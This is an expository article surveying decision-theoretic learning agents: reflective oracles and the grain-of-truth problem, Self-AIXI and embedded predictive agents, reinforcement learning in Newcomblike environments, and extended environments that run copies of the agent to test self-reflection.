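An agent can avoid this trap by Thompson sampling. It picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid.

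The main theorem of the 2016 paper applies to any game that a program with the oracle can simulate. It requires each agent's policy to be computable with the oracle and asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment in the set, its expected shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent is within ε of a best response approaches 1. Thompson sampling meets both requirements, so agents that use it approach an ε-Nash equilibrium without knowing the game in advance. The theorem covers only situations that arise in play, so the agents may respond badly in situations they never reach.

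### The 2025 theorems

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem in 2025. They write that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game.

Their theorem for that case covers any infinitely repeated computable game. It assumes that each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, gives some weight to every strategy that an opponent could compute with the shared oracle, and acts optimally on its beliefs. Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, play almost surely comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium and stays there. The players don't have to experiment deliberately or know that their opponents are Bayesian, though the 2016 paper had treated that knowledge as necessary.

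Surprisingly, this works in Matching Pennies, where the only equilibrium of a single round is to randomise. A Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly equal value. Foster and Young used this point in 2001 to argue that learning must fail. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so the players don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

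Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable, so it doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs, because it determines how to complete the predictions of programs that never stop. These completions can be chosen to make the two values exactly equal.

Thompson sampling in unknown games needs prior weights that sum to exactly 1 and that a program can compute to any precision. If the weights summed to less than 1, an agent might try to draw a hypothesis and never get one.

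All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is less of a problem for a single agent that predicts itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts them. It learns a model of its own behaviour, and at each step takes the action that would be best if it later behaved as the model predicts. As the model learns that the agent keeps improving on its predicted behaviour, it predicts further improvements, so planning one step ahead gradually achieves what planning many steps ahead would.

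This requires the agent's actual policy to be one of the policies its model includes. Catt and colleagues assumed this but did not construct a suitable set of policies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set, provided the environments use the same oracle. Self-AIXI predicts only the actions after the one it is choosing, so the philosophers' dispute over whether agents can predict their present choice does not apply to it.

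Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, so an action can be evidence about other agents. It also assigns a probability to its present action, but the fully optimising version ignores this probability when it chooses.

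Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the earlier payoffs, where each player either keeps $1 or gives the other $3. Whichever action it takes, the agent thinks there is a probability c that the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise expects the two choices to be unrelated. Cooperating costs the agent $1 but raises the amount it expects to receive by 3c dollars, because a copy would cooperate too. The agent therefore applies EDT to its learned beliefs and cooperates if c is above 1/3.

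An agent with separate beliefs can also learn to cooperate if it thinks that its environment might copy its moves. In the paper's repeated version, let α be the prior probability of such an environment, and let m be the probability, under the agent's other hypotheses, of an opponent who keeps defecting as long as both players defect. Two such agents end up cooperating if α is above m/(1 + m) and defecting if it is below. When m is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. However, these agents cooperate because they falsely believe that their moves cause the other's moves, whereas the embedded agent needs only to believe that the other player is similar.

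The paper's first main theorem shows that an agent's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities if the agent meets two conditions. It must give some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, and it must give every finite history some probability, so that it can work out what would follow from any action. The second theorem covers several agents that all meet these conditions and plan optimally. After some finite time, each plays a best response to its own beliefs, and with probability above 1 − ε its predictions are within ε of the truth.

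The second theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the agents' predictions have to be accurate only about what actually happens. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, satisfies the theorem's conclusion for some choice of beliefs. The agents could therefore keep following bad policies, like the two players who never tried a different coin.

A third theorem covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-predictions after that. It also assumes that an unusual action never leaves the agent much worse at planning than its normal actions do. The paper shows that universal priors like AIXI's don't meet this condition. The condition isn't necessary for agents that plan further and further ahead with increasing accuracy.

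To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, the paper either extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes or uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor. A program can query this oracle for the probability of the next bit of a sequence, according to a mixture of all the programs that can query the same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it excludes programs that never halt from its predictions. Its drawback is that all agents using it must have the same prior.

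### Rewards that depend on the policy

These ideal agents need an oracle. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses much simpler programs, which usually assume that rewards depend only on the current situation and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when this assumption is false. In a Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the next situation can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action.

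Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose a trial has the car drive cautiously on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which. Cautious driving may turn out better. But if everyone knows that the car is always cautious, other drivers may cut in front of it. This wouldn't show up in the trial, because other drivers respond to the car's policy and not to its driving on a particular day.

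Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem in this form with smaller payoffs. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and the agent receives the following on average:

| Action | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

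Taking both boxes always looks better by 5, but a policy of taking one box with probability p earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. This rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one.

A value-learning agent estimates the average reward of each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. In this problem, it learns that taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, and ends up earning 5 instead of 10. Its estimates are correct for its current policy, but it never compares that policy with others.

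Bell and colleagues' main theorem is that any policy such an agent settles on must be strongly ratifiable, which means that every action the policy uses is optimal given that the agent follows it. The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of taking an action other than the one with the highest estimate shrinks to zero, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. In the example above, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

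If rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a strongly ratifiable policy exists. There may be several, as in a coordination game against an opponent with the same policy, where each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. The agent can settle on always choosing a or always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable.

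An agent that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because its estimates for untried actions may stay wrong. The theorem then requires only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. An agent that always takes one box meets this condition, since it takes only one action. It can earn 10, but only because it never finds out that taking both boxes would look better.

### A learner that never settles

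An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and assume that Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does.

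If the agent stays with probability q, staying earns 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing earns 10q. The two averages are equal only when q = 1/2, so this is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, earning 5 on average.

An ε-greedy agent, a common design, takes the action with the higher estimate, except for a small probability ε of taking the other. With ε = 0.1 and a higher estimate for staying, the agent stays 90% of the time. Staying then earns 1 on average, while fleeing earns 9, so the agent's estimate for staying falls below its estimate for fleeing and the agent switches. Fleeing now earns 1 on average and staying earns 9, so the agent eventually switches back.

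This agent can never settle, because the only policy it could settle on is an even mixture, and it always takes one action with probability 1 − ε. In each round it earns 20ε(1 − ε) on average, or 1.8 when ε = 0.1. This average falls to zero as ε does, because Death almost always finds an agent that rarely explores. Over many rounds the agent may visit each city equally often, but this doesn't help if Death can predict which one it currently prefers.

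A softmax agent gives higher probability to actions with higher estimates, and its probabilities change more smoothly. Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If an agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is the ratifiable policy. The agents reliably found it if they became greedier slowly enough.

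Smoothness doesn't always lead to convergence. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem where an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax agent that gets close to it tends to move away. They prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

Bell and colleagues also suspect that agents fail to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that mostly plays rock learns that paper does better, and once it mostly plays paper, it learns that scissors does better, and so on. In five runs with ε = 0.01, ε-greedy agents kept cycling through the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. They haven't proved that the cycling continues forever.

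The obvious repair is to assign values to whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right with probability α. Always taking one box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent correctly switched from two boxes to one at that threshold. This shows that it compares policies correctly, but because it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the test doesn't show whether it could learn for itself that the prediction depends on its policy.

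### Environments that run the agent

In Bell and colleagues' model, the environment responds to the agent's action probabilities in the situations the agent may face. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, go further by giving the environment the whole agent as a function. Such an "extended environment" can run the agent on any history, including one that never happened, and base the next reward on the result. The agent receives only ordinary observations and rewards.

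Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many environments that simulate it, because otherwise many of the rewards will seem random. Their software library contains 25 of these environments, and they intend an agent's average score as a rough measure of self-reflection.

In one of these environments, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button with probability 25% on each turn. If there is a button, pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent on the same history, but with a button in the latest observation. The agent gets −1 if the copy pushes the button and 1 if it doesn't.

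If an agent pushes buttons with probability p, it averages 2p − 1 on turns with a button and 1 − 2p on the others. Its overall average is

0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p.

The agent therefore does best by never pushing a button, which earns 0.5 per turn, while always pushing earns −0.5. But whenever a button appears, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing, and lowers later rewards only if it changes the agent's policy. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same difficulty after reaching town.

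Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds. Q-learning and DQN estimate the values of actions (DQN uses a neural network to do this), while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

| Learner | Average reward per turn | Pushing rate that would earn the same |
|---|---|---|
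| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that pushes buttons half the time, which would average zero. The two value learners behaved much as Bell and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The theorem doesn't cover A2C or PPO, which adjust the policy directly, but they didn't solve the problem either.

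Alexander and colleagues also devised a simple transformation that turns one agent into another. In an early version of the paper, they reported that the transformation seemed to increase self-reflection. In the journal version, they claim only that in experiments it seemed to improve some standard agents' performance in a certain type of extended environment.

A high score in one environment isn't good evidence of self-reflection. A program that never pushes anything earns 0.5 in Tempting Button without considering its own behaviour. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such lucky matches, but the result then depends on which environments the library includes. Alexander and colleagues chose the environments in their library for being interesting, and they describe the measure as a first approximation.

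Another environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. It runs a copy of the agent on the same history with every reward set to zero, then gives the agent a reward of 1 if the copy takes the same action and −1 if it doesn't. If an agent notices this pattern and starts ignoring rewards because doing so earns more, the copy may act differently, since it has seen only zeros and has no such reason. This resembles Adam's bonus for choosing irrationally, except that an agent can succeed here if it has ignored rewards from the start.

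The software makes this test practical by training one copy alongside the agent, with all the copy's rewards set to zero. This shortcut doesn't work in a third environment, which rewards the agent for acting as though its history had happened in reverse. Each new event goes at the beginning of the copy's history, so the environment has to train a new copy from scratch on every turn. Over 100,000 turns, this would take about five billion training steps.

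### What a copy leaves out

An extended environment can run the agent and train new copies of it, but it doesn't have to read the agent's code. Each run shows only what the agent does on one history. For example, an agent might read 30-bit observations and push the button on all but one of them. There are about a billion possible observations, so 1,000 random tests have about one chance in a million of finding the exception, while someone who could read the program might find it in a single line.

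An agent that can read a program's description can also prove facts about the program's behavior on every input at once, or about a program that would take too long to run. FairBot relies on such proofs, and programs with a reflective oracle also work from each other's descriptions. If two programs could only run copies of each other, trying to predict each other would again lead to an infinite regress.

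An environment that has an agent's code may still need to run copies of the agent. Bell and colleagues point out that it may be too hard to work out the agent's exact probabilities from its code, but the environment can always estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. These estimates also change smoothly with the policy. If a predictor fills the box only when the probability of one-boxing is above 50%, a tiny change in the agent can completely change the contents. If the predictor instead runs the agent once and fills the box when that run one-boxes, the chance of a full box rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, and a ratifiable policy is certain to exist.

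The agent in an extended environment has neither its own source code nor a copy of itself to run. A copy would be enough to explain the rewards in Tempting Button. On each turn without a button, the agent could run the copy to see what it would do if there were one, and notice that the reward is −1 whenever the copy would push it. A copy would be less useful in another of the library's environments, which rewards agents for behaving as though they had a particular learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each new experience changes an agent. An agent with its source code could usually read its learning rate there, but an agent with only a copy would have to train the copy on different experiences and measure how much its behaviour changed.
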